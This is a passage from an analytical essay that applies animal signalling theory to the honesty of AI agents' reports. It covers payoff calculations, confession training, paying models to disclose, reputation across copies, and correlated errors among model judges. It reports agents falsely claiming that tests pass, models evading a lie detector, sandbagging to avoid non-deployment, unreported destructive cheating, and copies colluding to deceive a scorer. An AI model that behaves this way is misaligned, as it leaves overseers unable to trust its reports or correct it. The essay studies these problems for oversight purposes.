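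Another experiment would test whether a receiver that adapts matters as much as signalling theory implies. Researchers could train two copies of a coding agent on the same tasks, one with a fixed grader and one with a grader that also learns and loses points whenever it accepts broken work. With the fixed grader, the agent should come to make false reports wherever they fool the grader. With the learning grader, false reports should settle at a rate researchers can calculate beforehand from the payoffs, as in the mating example. If both copies ended up making false reports equally often, the biologists' account of equilibrium would be a poor guide to training.

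Developers could also calculate the covariance between *w* and false reporting over a large training run, separately for tasks where the grader checks the work and tasks where it only reads the report. A positive covariance on the unchecked tasks would show that training was spreading false reports there, however the final model scored on honesty tests. For reward-seeking, researchers could continue Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on many more kinds of task while holding compute fixed, then repeat the test that found no effect.

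## What a false report costs an AI system

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, regardless of meaning. "The tests pass" therefore takes as much computation when it is false as when it is true. If a signal takes the same effort from every sender, that effort can't distinguish honest senders from dishonest ones. An honest report may even take more computation than a false one, because the model has to run the tests to know the result, and explaining a failure takes more words than denying it.

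Computation also isn't a cost in the sense the theory needs. Számadó and colleagues criticise biologists for treating the energy or hormones that go into a signal as losses of fitness. They prefer to call these an investment, because an animal may use energy on a display and leave more offspring as a result. The chip time behind a report likewise isn't in itself a loss to the agent. The agent's developer or customer pays for it, and it affects how the agent reports only if someone turns it into a score, for example by marking down long answers.

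### Cheap imitations of effort

People often treat effort as evidence of quality. A contractor who hands over forty pages of careful documentation has probably done careful work, because a careless one wouldn't have bothered. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that this inference fails for AI systems. Anything that would be a costly signal from a person, such as a working script, "can be diluted by cheap talk" from an AI that only looks competent. Users must then check the work themselves, and the difficulty depends on how well they know the subject and understand AI.

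Hila is right that length and fluency no longer separate good work from bad, because a model can write forty careful-looking pages about work it never did. But Hila goes too far in extending this claim to all costly signalling by an AI system. Testing the work can still provide evidence when a report's appearance doesn't. An engineer who can run a script on her own machine will soon find out whether it works, even if many broken scripts look just like it.

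Without such a test, the agent's words are like the imaginary telegraph in the essay *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs*. If gazelles could telegraph a cheetah, any gazelle would claim to be too fast to catch, so the cheetah would have no reason to read the messages. The essay adds that opponents can still communicate using messages that take little effort to send if lying has serious consequences for the liar. Social sanctions are enough, though they work best for claims that someone can verify.

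### How much cheap talk can convey

An agent and an engineer usually want similar things, unlike the gazelle and the cheetah. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard economic model of how much costless messages can convey when the sender and receiver have similar interests.

Let *ω* be the true quality of the agent's work, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent knows *ω* and sends a message. The engineer then chooses *a*, how much to rely on the work. She wants *a* to equal *ω*, so her loss is (*a* − *ω*)². The agent wants her to rely on the work slightly more than it deserves, so its loss is (*a* − *ω* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias.

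Exact reports can't last under these conditions. If the engineer believed the numbers, an agent with a bias of 0.05 and work worth 0.60 would report 0.65. If she learned to subtract 0.05, it would report 0.70, and so on. Broad categories are more stable because an agent can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may make her rely on the work more than the agent wants. Crawford and Sobel showed that communication at equilibrium always takes this form, with the sender in effect reporting only which interval the state lies in.

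The number of intervals follows from what happens at the boundaries. When the engineer hears a category, her best response is its midpoint. An agent whose work lies exactly on a boundary *t* must be indifferent between the categories on either side, so its ideal response, *t* + *b*, must be halfway between their midpoints. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* intervals, the extra lengths add up to 2*bN*(*N* − 1). They have to fit on a scale of length 1, so *N* different messages are possible only if

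2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. With a bias of 0.25, it is 1 for two messages, so the engineer can't learn anything from the messages.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | From 0.02 long at the bottom to 0.26 long at the top |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 |
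| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.30, 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

The top interval is always the widest, so an agent that leans towards good news can be precise only about bad news. With a bias of 0.05, its best rating covers everything from just below average to perfect. Dean (2017) derives these results in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* and points out that the words themselves don't matter, so the names of football teams would work as well. There is also always an equilibrium in which the sender picks messages at random and the receiver ignores them.

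These limits assume that messages arrive as sent. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that a small risk of garbling can improve communication. The engineer then treats a bad rating as a possible mistake and reacts less harshly, which is closer to what the agent wants. With a bias of 0.1 and a 1 in 126 chance of garbling, the agent can use three categories instead of two, and the engineer's average loss falls by about 3%. With enough noise, even an agent with a bias between 0.25 and 0.5 can convey some information.

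### Language models reveal more than the theory allows

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in this game. They told each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages. The models typically announced the true state plus their bias rather than using broad categories, so a model with a bias of 0.01 and a state of 0.60 would report 0.61. With a bias of 0.12, the messages removed about 82% of the uncertainty about the state, compared with 18% at the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of stressing honesty made almost no difference.

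This result is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because the game gave the models no reason to be vague. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it estimated the exaggeration and subtracted it. With such a receiver, vagueness only increases the sender's loss. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told models how many categories the equilibrium has, reasoning models often named the correct interval, but the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 comparisons. The researchers conclude that the experiment can't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

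In laboratory versions of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, people reveal more than the theory predicts. One explanation is that lying has a cost even when messages look free. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds this cost to the model. When the cost is zero, the game is ordinary cheap talk, and when it is very large, senders come close to telling the truth. At costs in between, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts what she hears, so a sender that told the truth would seem worse than it was. However high the cost, some of the best senders still send the same top messages, because there are no higher messages they could use to exaggerate.

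Kartik mentions three sources of lying costs, each with a possible counterpart in an AI system. A taxpayer may be penalized after a random audit, and an agent may lose reward after a check. A manager has to spend time falsifying accounts, and an agent may have to invent a convincing test log. Some people dislike lying, and training might give a model a similar aversion. Whether any of these is a cost to the agent depends on what replaces fitness as the measure of cost.

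### What could replace fitness?

Reward is the most obvious thing an AI system could lose by making a false report, since training makes low-scoring reports rarer whether or not the model represents the reason. But reward no longer matters once training ends, so an engineer who catches a released agent in a lie takes no reward away from it.

A false report may also set back a goal the model has learned. Suppose training has given an agent a strong tendency to get its code accepted. If a false report leads the engineer to reject all its later work, the agent does worse by its own standards, even after release. But it loses nothing in this way if its goal is only to finish the current conversation.

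Developers can also modify a model or withdraw it. Withdrawing a model stops its reports but can't teach it anything. Retraining changes its later reports, but whether the model loses anything depends on whether it has a goal that retraining would frustrate. A fine on the developer changes the model's reports only if the developer responds by changing the model.

The cost of a false report can shape a model during training, or the model can anticipate that cost when it writes a report. Natural selection mostly works in the first way, while threats and contracts between people work in the second. The same penalty can do both, but honesty produced by training fails under different conditions from honesty produced by anticipating a penalty.

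A model trained through penalties to report honestly may keep doing so when nobody checks, because it acts from habit and not from a prediction that it will be penalised. The habit can fail in situations unlike those in training, and a new penalty has no effect until the developer trains the model with it. A model that anticipates penalties, as the late o3 checkpoint in Højmark and colleagues' experiment seemed to do, can respond to a new one immediately, but the prospect of a penalty gives it no reason to be honest when it believes nobody will check.

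### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose the coding agent has failed to fix the fault. If it admits this, it earns 0.3 for its partial work. If it claims success and the grader believes it, it earns 1. If the grader catches the false claim, the agent loses *F*. Let *d* be the chance that the grader catches it. On average, the false claim earns (1 − *d*) − *dF*, so admitting failure pays better only if

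0.3 > (1 − *d*) − *dF*, which means *F* > 0.7/*d* − 1

| Chance of catching a false claim | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 1% | 69 |

The penalty has to be more than 2.5 times the full reward for success at a detection rate of 20%, and more than 13 times at 5%. If scores can't go below zero, the penalty can't be more than zero, so the grader must catch over 70% of false claims.

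Very large penalties create problems. A grader that catches 5% of false claims will catch none of eight such claims about two-thirds of the time, so in many training batches the lies will look like the best answers. Over a long run the averages should still favour honesty, but the signal is noisy. If a grader also wrongly flags 2% of true claims of success, a penalty of 13 reduces their average reward from 1 to 0.72, and an agent with working software has less reason to report that it works. Honesty therefore depends on how much more often the grader penalises false claims than true ones.

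A model that anticipates penalties responds to the detection rate it expects, rather than the actual rate. Suppose a developer catches 20% of false claims and penalises each one by 3, which is enough to make a false claim worth less than an admission. If the model expects a detection rate of only 5%, it will still value a false claim at 0.8, far more than the 0.3 for an admission. If the model instead overestimates the detection rate, the developer benefits, because a smaller penalty is enough to keep it honest.

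### Lies that are harder to catch

The calculation assumes that all false claims are equally easy to detect, which is unrealistic. Suppose half of the agent's false claims are crude and the grader catches 38% of them, while the other half are subtle and the grader catches 2%. The average detection rate is 20%, so a penalty of 2.5 seems just enough to make lying no better than honesty.

The crude lies earn −0.33 on average, while the subtle ones earn 0.93, three times as much as an honest admission. Training will therefore make the crude lies rarer and the subtle ones more common. As the mixture changes, the average detection rate falls towards 2%, and the penalty needed to deter lying rises to 34. A penalty on detected lies always makes lying less rewarding in general, but it also makes undetectable lies more rewarding relative to other lies. To deter lying completely, the penalty must be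 large enough to deter the hardest-to-catch lie the model can find.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity to help label training data. An undetected lie scored 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If every lie were equally likely to be caught, telling the truth would score higher on average once the detector caught more than a third of lies. Some models became honest, but others learned to lie in ways the detector missed, even when it had originally caught well over a third of lies. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy, on how freely the model could try out new answers during training, and on how strongly training kept it close to a model that was already fairly honest.

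The detector, like a fixed grader, couldn't adapt while the model searched for its weaknesses. Exploration mattered because training can reward an evasive lie only if the model produces it.

### Rewarding admissions separately

A developer can also increase the reward for admitting failure. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 would reduce the penalty needed at a detection rate of 5% from 13 to 3. But when a single score covers both the work and the report, an agent could then earn almost as much by giving up and saying so as by doing the work.

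*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. When a system message asks for a confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and receives another for the admission.

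Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and collect the reward. They don't assume that the judge that grades confessions is hard to fool. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. The judge might believe a false denial half the time. But an honest confession can show how the cheating worked, and if the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

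As in the penalty calculation, a denial succeeds with probability 1 − *d*. If an honest confession succeeds with probability *v*, honesty is the better strategy when *v* > 1 − *d*. This condition requires no penalty and doesn't depend on how badly the task went, but it is hard to meet when lies are hard to catch. If the judge catches only 5% of false denials, it must accept more than 95% of honest confessions. That may be achievable for blatant cheating, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated. Rewarding confessions is less likely to deter a model that knows which denials will succeed, since a judge can check "nothing went wrong" only by checking all the work.

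OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, including cheating on tests and breaking instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher than this unless the model misbehaved every time. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, it failed to confess 8.8% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, including over ambiguous instructions and mistakes the model hadn't noticed, rather than to attempts to mislead.

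A more revealing experiment used a judge that was bad at counting to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the judge increasingly accepted the false counts. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. The judge was just as easy to fool about the confessions, so its skill can't explain the difference. Barak and colleagues argue that writing the text correctly was hard, while admitting failure was easy. This is a new form of Kartik's cost of falsification, because a convincing lie takes more skill than the truth.

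In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after improved training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit breaking an instruction instead of saying it was unsure. An apparent exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues treat these cases as borderline, but a developer would most need to know the motive.

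*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. It also points out that confession training changes the same parameters that produce the main answer, so rewarding confessions and answers separately doesn't guarantee that the effects stay separate. Its own method puts the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work.

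Confessions don't make the original report honest. An agent could tell the engineer that the tests pass and then confess to the developer that it rewrote them. The engineer benefits only if someone shows her the confession. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it, and calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept.

The protection also covers only the reward, so a developer who reads a confession could still retrain or withdraw the model because of it. This would not matter to a model whose only goal is a high score. But if a model has a goal that retraining would remove, it could have a good reason not to confess, and the reward for confessing may not outweigh that reason.

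### Paying an AI to disclose

Some researchers, including Lukas Finnveden in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), have proposed offering such a model something it wants in exchange for the truth. A developer might reward a model for giving evidence that its goals differ from the developer's, or for showing its full ability in a test instead of sandbagging. The reward could be computing time to use as it likes, or money to give to causes it chooses, with oversight to stop the model from using either to seize power.

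An offer like this also needs a differential trade-off. If the developer paid for any claim of misalignment, every model with a use for the payment would make one, as Rosu and Wang's auditor made up alarming findings when it was rewarded for alarm alone. Finnveden therefore says that claims should ideally come with evidence the developer can evaluate. That should make the payment harder to collect for a model with no misalignment to reveal.

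The larger difficulty is that the model has good reason to doubt the offer. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, and they control what a model sees and remembers. The model may reasonably suspect that a generous offer is another test, in which it will give up its secret and get nothing. Suppose the model values what it would lose by disclosing at 10 and the payment at 15. It should accept only if it thinks the chance of payment is above two-thirds. The developer is now the sender, and its promise is cheap talk to a model that knows the developer often sends false signals.

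Finnveden proposes three remedies, which developers could combine.

- Developers would never make fake offers of this kind, even in experiments. They would lose the chance to study how models respond to such offers when they are false, but could go on testing models in other invented situations.
- They would choose a particular string of text and never lie to a model when it is present, outside the earliest stage of training. Filters would stop users from typing it.
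- They would promise to compensate models that suffered by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them. To make this possible, they would keep the models and records of what happened.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary company. The company would place its most important statements between special tags and log every authorised use of them. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter, and the company would promise not to retaliate against employees who exposed violations. It would also keep the parameters of every model it had deployed, unless a model asked otherwise. The draft includes only a statement of intent on compensation, because Forethought hasn't worked out the details.

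These rules would give the developer something to lose by lying. A false statement between the tags could end up in a public report, and later models that learned about it would have less reason to accept offers, much as a jay that gives false alarms loses its neighbours' trust. But a jay can see for itself whether there is a hawk, whereas a model learns about the log, the officer and the reports from data that the developer selected. Forethought acknowledges that a company could fake this evidence, but thinks advanced models may be able to tell real public discussion from invented, or may judge that a company would be unlikely to go to the trouble.

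A cryptographic signature may not solve the problem, because Finnveden knows of no way for a language model to check one without outside tools, which the developer could tamper with. The offers would be more credible if the developer weren't the only source of evidence about them. Both documents are proposals, and Forethought calls its own a rough research note. A developer could start by measuring how often models believe true offers. Until models can distinguish true offers from false ones, the developer will learn little from a refusal, since the model may have nothing to disclose or may not expect to be paid.

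### Does trade-off theory survive the change of currency?

Trade-off theory's central claim, that honesty depends on what a cheat would lose relative to what it would gain, does carry over to AI reports. The penalty condition is the gazelle calculation with reward in place of survival, and it doesn't require the agent to have offspring. Neither does confession training, which works, if Barak and colleagues are right, because it makes telling the truth a better way to earn reward than lying.

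Hunger, injury and lost matings all affect an animal's reproductive success, so a biologist can in principle add up their costs. For an AI system, reward, a learned goal and the threat of withdrawal have no common unit, and they can favour different reports. For example, an agent may have learned from reward to admit mistakes but hide the one fact that would get it retrained. Anyone who claims that lying "costs" an AI system something therefore has to specify the kind of cost and show that it affects what the system reports.

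Researchers who test signalling theory on an AI system should decide before the experiment what counts as a cost of a false report, and should measure that cost independently of the model's honesty. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could attribute any unexpected honesty to an aversion to lying and count that aversion as a cost. The theory is already hard to refute in animals, and this would make it impossible to refute in AI systems.

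A version of the Budapest experiment would be a fair test. Researchers would train copies of a coding agent on tasks that it often fails, using the payoffs above and a checker that catches 20% of false claims of success, whatever their wording. They would vary the penalty from well below 2.5 to well above it. Separately, they would deduct a fixed amount from the payoff for every report, true or false. Trade-off theory predicts that honesty will rise sharply as the penalty passes 2.5 and that the fixed deduction will make no difference. If the fixed deduction made the reports more honest, the handicap principle would be worth reconsidering. If the penalty made no difference, trade-off theory would have failed in the setting where it should work best.

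The researchers could then tell the trained agents, truthfully, that the checks had stopped. They would need to give the agents a reason to believe this, just as they would with an offer of payment. If some agents then began to lie, they had been honest because they anticipated the penalty, whereas those that stayed honest had been shaped by it during training.

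## One developer, many copies

Models of animal signalling usually describe a population of senders, each with its own interests. The senders differ in hidden ways, such as strength or hunger, and a strategy becomes more common if the animals that use it leave more offspring than average. Most of these assumptions fail when an AI developer runs millions of copies of one model. The copies share one strategy, which changes only when the developer changes it.

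Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, make the assumptions explicit. They use the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child knows whether it is needy or healthy and a parent sees only whether it begs. The share *x* of children that use a given strategy changes at the rate *x*(*f* − *m*), where *f* is that strategy's fitness and *m* is the average fitness of all children. If 10% of children always beg, and their fitness is 0.1 above the average, their share rises to about 11% in the next generation. Parents' strategies follow the same rule.

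When begging is not costly enough to keep it fully honest, the proportions of parents and children using each strategy rise and fall in a cycle. Exaggerated begging spreads while parents respond to it. Parents that never give then become more common, which favours children that beg only when needy, until parents do better by responding again. The cycle surrounds a hybrid equilibrium like the one in the earlier mating example. In simulations with random payoffs and starting populations, Kane and Zollman found that such partly honest systems evolved far more often than fully honest ones with costly signals.

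*The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* describes a similar correction among plants that warn their neighbours of attack. A false warning can benefit a plant because competing neighbours waste resources on defence. But the neighbours then evolve to ignore warnings, so false ones last only if they are rare.

### When every copy has the same strategy

Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, models contests in which weak animals can bluff by using the signal of strong ones. In a stable mixture of honesty and bluffing, either a fixed share of weak animals always bluffs or every weak animal bluffs with the same probability. Other modellers had failed to find stable mixtures, and Számadó attributes the disagreement mainly to the costs they assumed and the strategies their models started with.

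A mixture of honest signals and bluffs can arise because some animals always bluff or because every animal bluffs at the same rate. The difference doesn't matter to receivers who can't recognise individuals, but those who can are better off if some animals always bluff, because they can learn which ones to ignore. Copies of a model are like the second case, in which every animal bluffs at the same rate. If one copy of a coding agent makes false reports 5% of the time in some situation, so does every other copy, and an engineer who starts a new session gets an agent with the same rate of false reports.

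Copies also don't differ in quality as animals do. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* derives honest signalling from such differences. A low-quality animal that imitates a high-quality one must move further from the form that would otherwise suit it best, so the imitation harms it more. Copies differ only in how their particular jobs went, so an engineer has no better copy to look for.

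Suppose a new release raises the share of false reports from 5% to 30%. Every copy running it changes at once. Engineers may become suspicious, but unlike in Kane and Zollman's game, their suspicion doesn't make honest copies multiply. The rate stays at 30% until the developer corrects the model or customers move to a competitor.

Control by one developer could also limit lying. A healthy chick that begs loses little trust, because it has almost no effect on how much parents in general trust begging. A developer whose copies write most of the reports an engineer reads would lose much more if false reports made the engineer trust those copies less.

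Suppose the agent succeeds at 60 of every 100 jobs, and engineers accept its claims of success if at least 80% are true. If the agent claimed success every time, only 60% of its claims would be true, so the engineers would stop accepting them. A developer that wanted to maximize acceptances would allow 15 false claims, since 60 out of 75 is exactly 80%, and would have the agent admit the other 25 failures. Real developers usually benefit from software that works, and they may not know how often their agents misreport. But concern for reputation alone would give them little reason to remove false reports that customers tolerate.

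### Whose reputation is it?

Vervet monkeys learn to ignore an unreliable caller. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes playback experiments in which a monkey repeatedly heard one individual's "wrr", a call vervets give when they meet a neighbouring group. The listener soon stopped responding, and she then also responded weakly to the same individual's "chutter", which sounds different but has a similar meaning. But a monkey that had learned to ignore an individual's leopard alarms still responded strongly to that individual's eagle alarms.

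Allen, who helped plan the experiments, notes in *Information and uncertainty in meerkats and monkeys* (2013) that the distrust applied only to calls from the same individual, so the monkeys must have recognised the caller's voice. Other researchers tried a version of the experiment on meerkats and found no carry-over from one call to another, so even social animals don't always keep track of which callers are unreliable.

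A vervet that loses its neighbours' trust has to go on living with them. A copy of a coding agent may keep no memory of a job once the session ends and may never meet the engineer again, in which case her distrust does not harm that copy.

A single false report is stronger evidence when the sender has copies. Suppose an engineer thinks a new model is equally likely to be careful, with 2% of its reports false, or careless, with 20% false. One false report raises the probability that it is careless to 91%. If she instead learns of 20 reports, all true, the probability that it is careful rises to 98%. Those reports could come from 20 copies working for 20 different people. One true report from each of 20 jays would tell her much less about any one jay.

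She still has to allow for differences between jobs. The small model in *Truthgate* marked unfinished work as "done" under one prompt but not under others, although its parameters were the same. A model might also report test results accurately but fail to mention deleted files, so it may be better for her to limit her distrust to related subjects, as the vervets did.

Reputation attaches mainly to the model version and, through it, to the developer, which can lose customers and retrain the model. Rosenstock argues that companies can't choose which of their outputs people treat as evidence about their conduct. A false report from one copy can therefore damage the developer's reputation even if the developer never intended to send a signal.

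Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives an idea of how much versions differ. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Cheating is not the same as misreporting, but an agent that cheats without saying so misleads its user. The table combines figures from the tracker and Faisal's article.

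| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |

Knowing the developer helps somewhat in predicting how often a model cheats, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But an engineer who judged Claude Opus 5.5 by the record of Opus 5 would have expected more than three times as much cheating as Gray Swan found. The estimate for Opus 5.5 is rough, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, but Opus 5's rate is well above that range. For Google's models, knowing the developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

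Unlike a vervet, an AI model can be replaced overnight by a different one with the same name. In the earlier calculation, the engineer was 98% sure she had a careful model. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that a new release has made the old record worthless, her confidence falls to 84% before she reads any of the new model's reports. The old record is still useful to the extent that the developer kept the same data, graders and training methods.

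### Copies and kin

Identical copies look like an extreme case of kinship, which creates common interest among animals. The Sidney game represents relatedness as a number, *k*. A healthy child gains *b* from extra food, and the parent loses *d* by giving it. The interests of child and parent conflict when *b* is greater than *kd*. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.5. If *k* is 0.5, the child in effect counts the parent's loss as 0.25, so it still gains by begging when healthy. If *k* were 0.8, it would count the loss as 0.4 and have no reason to exaggerate.

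*k* measures how closely the sender is related to the receiver. The copies may be identical to one another, but the engineer who receives their reports isn't a copy, so their similarity gives them no reason to be honest with her.

Identical parameters don't guarantee that copies share a goal. Animals help relatives because a gene that makes them do so can spread through the relatives' offspring. Training has no equivalent effect unless it rewards one copy for what another achieves. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, each may try to get the best price for its own client.

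However, agents can cooperate against a receiver. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on a cybersecurity benchmark in isolation. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This is worrying, but it is weak evidence that identical parameters create a common goal, because working on the same benchmark could give even unrelated agents a reason to cooperate. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving copies different tasks, or by mixing several models on the same task.

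If copies did share a goal that conflicted with the engineer's, kinship would make her position worse, because a copy she asked to check another's report might cover for the other copy.

### Five witnesses

Copies may make the same mistake even when they aren't trying to cover for one another. Suppose five independent witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. All five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, so when they agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. If their errors are instead fully correlated, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, and an engineer who has heard one of them learns nothing from the other four.

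Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to express how much independent information a panel contains. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The middle row of the table applies this to witnesses who all repeat a single judgement 40% of the time and otherwise judge independently, which makes the correlation between any two witnesses' errors 0.4.

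| Error correlation | Effective witnesses | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 88.5% | 86.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, a unanimous verdict is less reliable than majority verdicts in general. A four-to-one verdict is right 98.5% of the time, because in this example witnesses disagree only when they judge independently. Real witnesses can disagree without being fully independent, but when they all agree, they may all have made the same mistake.

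### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli tested nine language models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of similar accuracy would be expected to reach 99.99%. On two further sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel.

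People share errors too, but less so in this test. The corresponding figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8 effective judges. However, the comparison favours the humans because the annotators' majority answer counted as correct. If most annotators made the same mistake, Kohli's method would treat it as the truth.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that more accurate models often share more of their errors. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% of the time on another, where the rate expected by chance was about 13%.

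Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same tendency when models judged which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

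The correlation could arise partly because good models fail mainly on questions that are unusually hard or have a faulty answer key. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the small models' results, but the correlation barely changed, and they did not identify its cause. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests shared misconceptions and biases from training, as well as flawed questions, as possible causes. In its small comparison of 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

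A majority vote can hide a correct answer that one of the models gave. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

These studies compare different models, whereas the engineer's five witnesses may be copies of one. Hossain and colleagues tested a closer case, two versions of a model that differed only in the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second version added only 0.11 of an effective judge. The errors of exact copies should usually be at least as correlated. Asking a model several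 times can still average out mistakes caused by randomness in its word choice, but it won't remove a misconception or a habit of overstating success.

Most of this evidence comes from models that answered set questions or judged other answers. Errors in models' reports about their own work could be more correlated than these or less, so researchers need to measure them directly.

### When models judge similar models

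A shared error does more damage when a similar model is the grader, because training may then reward the error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested nine judge models and found that all gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

The evidence for loyalty to a company is weaker. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a Claude judge scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than others on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro judges gave them similar advantages of 0.39 and 0.35. The study concludes that the Claude models really were better. That is plausible, but the three judges could also share preferences that inflated the Claude models' scores. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) examined whether AI systems play down controversies about their creators. Some did, but the models that judged their answers showed no statistically significant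 bias towards their own companies.

These findings are consistent if the similarity between models matters more than which company made them. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors by leading models from different companies were about as correlated as errors by three Gemini models. An engineer who has a rival company's model check a report may therefore get a less independent check than she expects.

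### What copying makes possible

Detectives question suspects separately because invented stories tend to differ in their details. A developer can go further by saving a session just before the agent writes its report, then continuing it a hundred times with different questions. If the agent says in 90 continuations that the tests passed and in 10 that it never ran them, the developer knows to check whether the tests ran. Agreement is less reassuring than it would be among suspects, because identical copies can give the same false account without any contact.

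Asking agents about their own behaviour also has limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes security tests in which five leading models took forbidden shortcuts. When asked afterwards, the models described the shortcuts as wrong less than half the time. Questions work better when the developer can compare the answers with a record of what the agent did.

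Copies also make rare faults easier to find. If an agent makes a certain false report once in 1,000 jobs, a developer who runs 3,000 test jobs has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. No biologist could observe a jay in 3,000 identical situations. Britain's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to read this many records and label cheating in a model's reasoning and actions. Its staff compared the monitor with cases they had identified by hand, and treat the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Results from test jobs apply to ordinary work only if the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful for a model that recognises tests.

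A developer can then simultaneously correct every copy it runs, while natural selection may take many generations to make a dishonest strategy rare. The correction doesn't reach copies of openly released models on other people's computers, which can keep running the old version indefinitely.

### Does copying help on balance?

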